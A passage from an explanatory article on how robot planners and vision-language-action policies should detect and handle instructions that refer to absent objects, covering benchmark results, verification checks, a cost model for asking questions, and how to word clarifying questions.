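*ConflictVLA-Bench* covers a related case, in which the instruction names an absent object while the usual one stays in the scene. Eight policies still completed the original task, moving the usual object, 64.3% of the time on average, compared with about 90% when the instruction was valid. Hesitation would be a useful warning sign, but the policies showed little of it. Under the conflicting instructions, the arm's movements were on average 5% to 11% smaller for seven of the policies and 27.5% smaller for OpenVLA.

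Checking the result after an attempt is more promising, since a camera can confirm whether the gripper holds a mug. In VAP-TAMP's simulations, the success rate was 66.5% with checks before and after each action, 53.0% with checks only afterwards, and 41.5% with checks only beforehand. The researchers deliberately made many grasps and cuts fail, which favours checking afterwards. If the robot wrongly believes a dishwasher is present, however, it will already have pulled at the cupboard door by the time it checks the result.

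### What should follow a failed check

When the check does not find an object, the robot can look again, report the absence or ask a person. It should usually look again first if the view was poor or much of the room remains unsearched, because this takes none of the person's time and removes most false alarms. In a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, the robot lifts an object it is unsure about to its camera for a closer view and asks a person only if the model is still unsure.

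Their planner also puts a price on questions. Taking the right object earns 5 points, taking a wrong one costs 5 and asking costs 2. In a simplified version with one object, a reliable person and a probability p that the object is right, the average scores are

- act now: 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5
- ask first: 5p − 2

Asking is the best choice when p, the probability that the object is present, is between 0.4 and 0.6. At lower values the robot should leave the object alone, and at higher values it should act without asking. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 5 points to 20 raises the upper limit for asking to 0.9. The estimate of p has to come from the grounding check, because the planner's own estimate for the dishwasher is 0.88, which would lead the robot to act under the 5-point penalty.

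If a thorough search finds no dishwasher, the robot should report this and leave the mug where it is. If the person might know something the search could not reveal, such as a dishwasher behind a matching panel or in the next room, the robot should also ask. Su and colleagues leave this stage to future work, and their robot stops after reporting "not found".

The wording of the question matters because it can pass the planner's mistake on to the person. "Which dishwasher do you mean?" and "Sink or dishwasher?" both assume that there is a dishwasher. A better version is "I can't find a dishwasher in this kitchen. I looked under the counter and beside the sink. Is there one somewhere else?" This states the robot's doubt, lets the person tell whether the robot searched the wrong room, and allows them to answer "no".

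Automatically generated questions can easily omit the answer "there isn't one". Zhang and colleagues use a prompt to generate questions and likely answers, and it excludes vague answers such as "others" or "unknown". That makes sense when the target is on the table and the robot only has to identify it, but a question about a missing object has to include "there isn't one" among the answers.

A "yes" is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the dishwasher exists. Su and colleagues cite a study in which people recalled an object's location wrongly about once in seven trials. The robot should therefore ask where the dishwasher is and look there before it moves the mug. If the answer is "no", it can ask separately whether to use the sink, so that the person chooses the substitute. If a resident points out a dishwasher behind a panel, the robot should add it to its map so that it doesn't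 ask the same question again.
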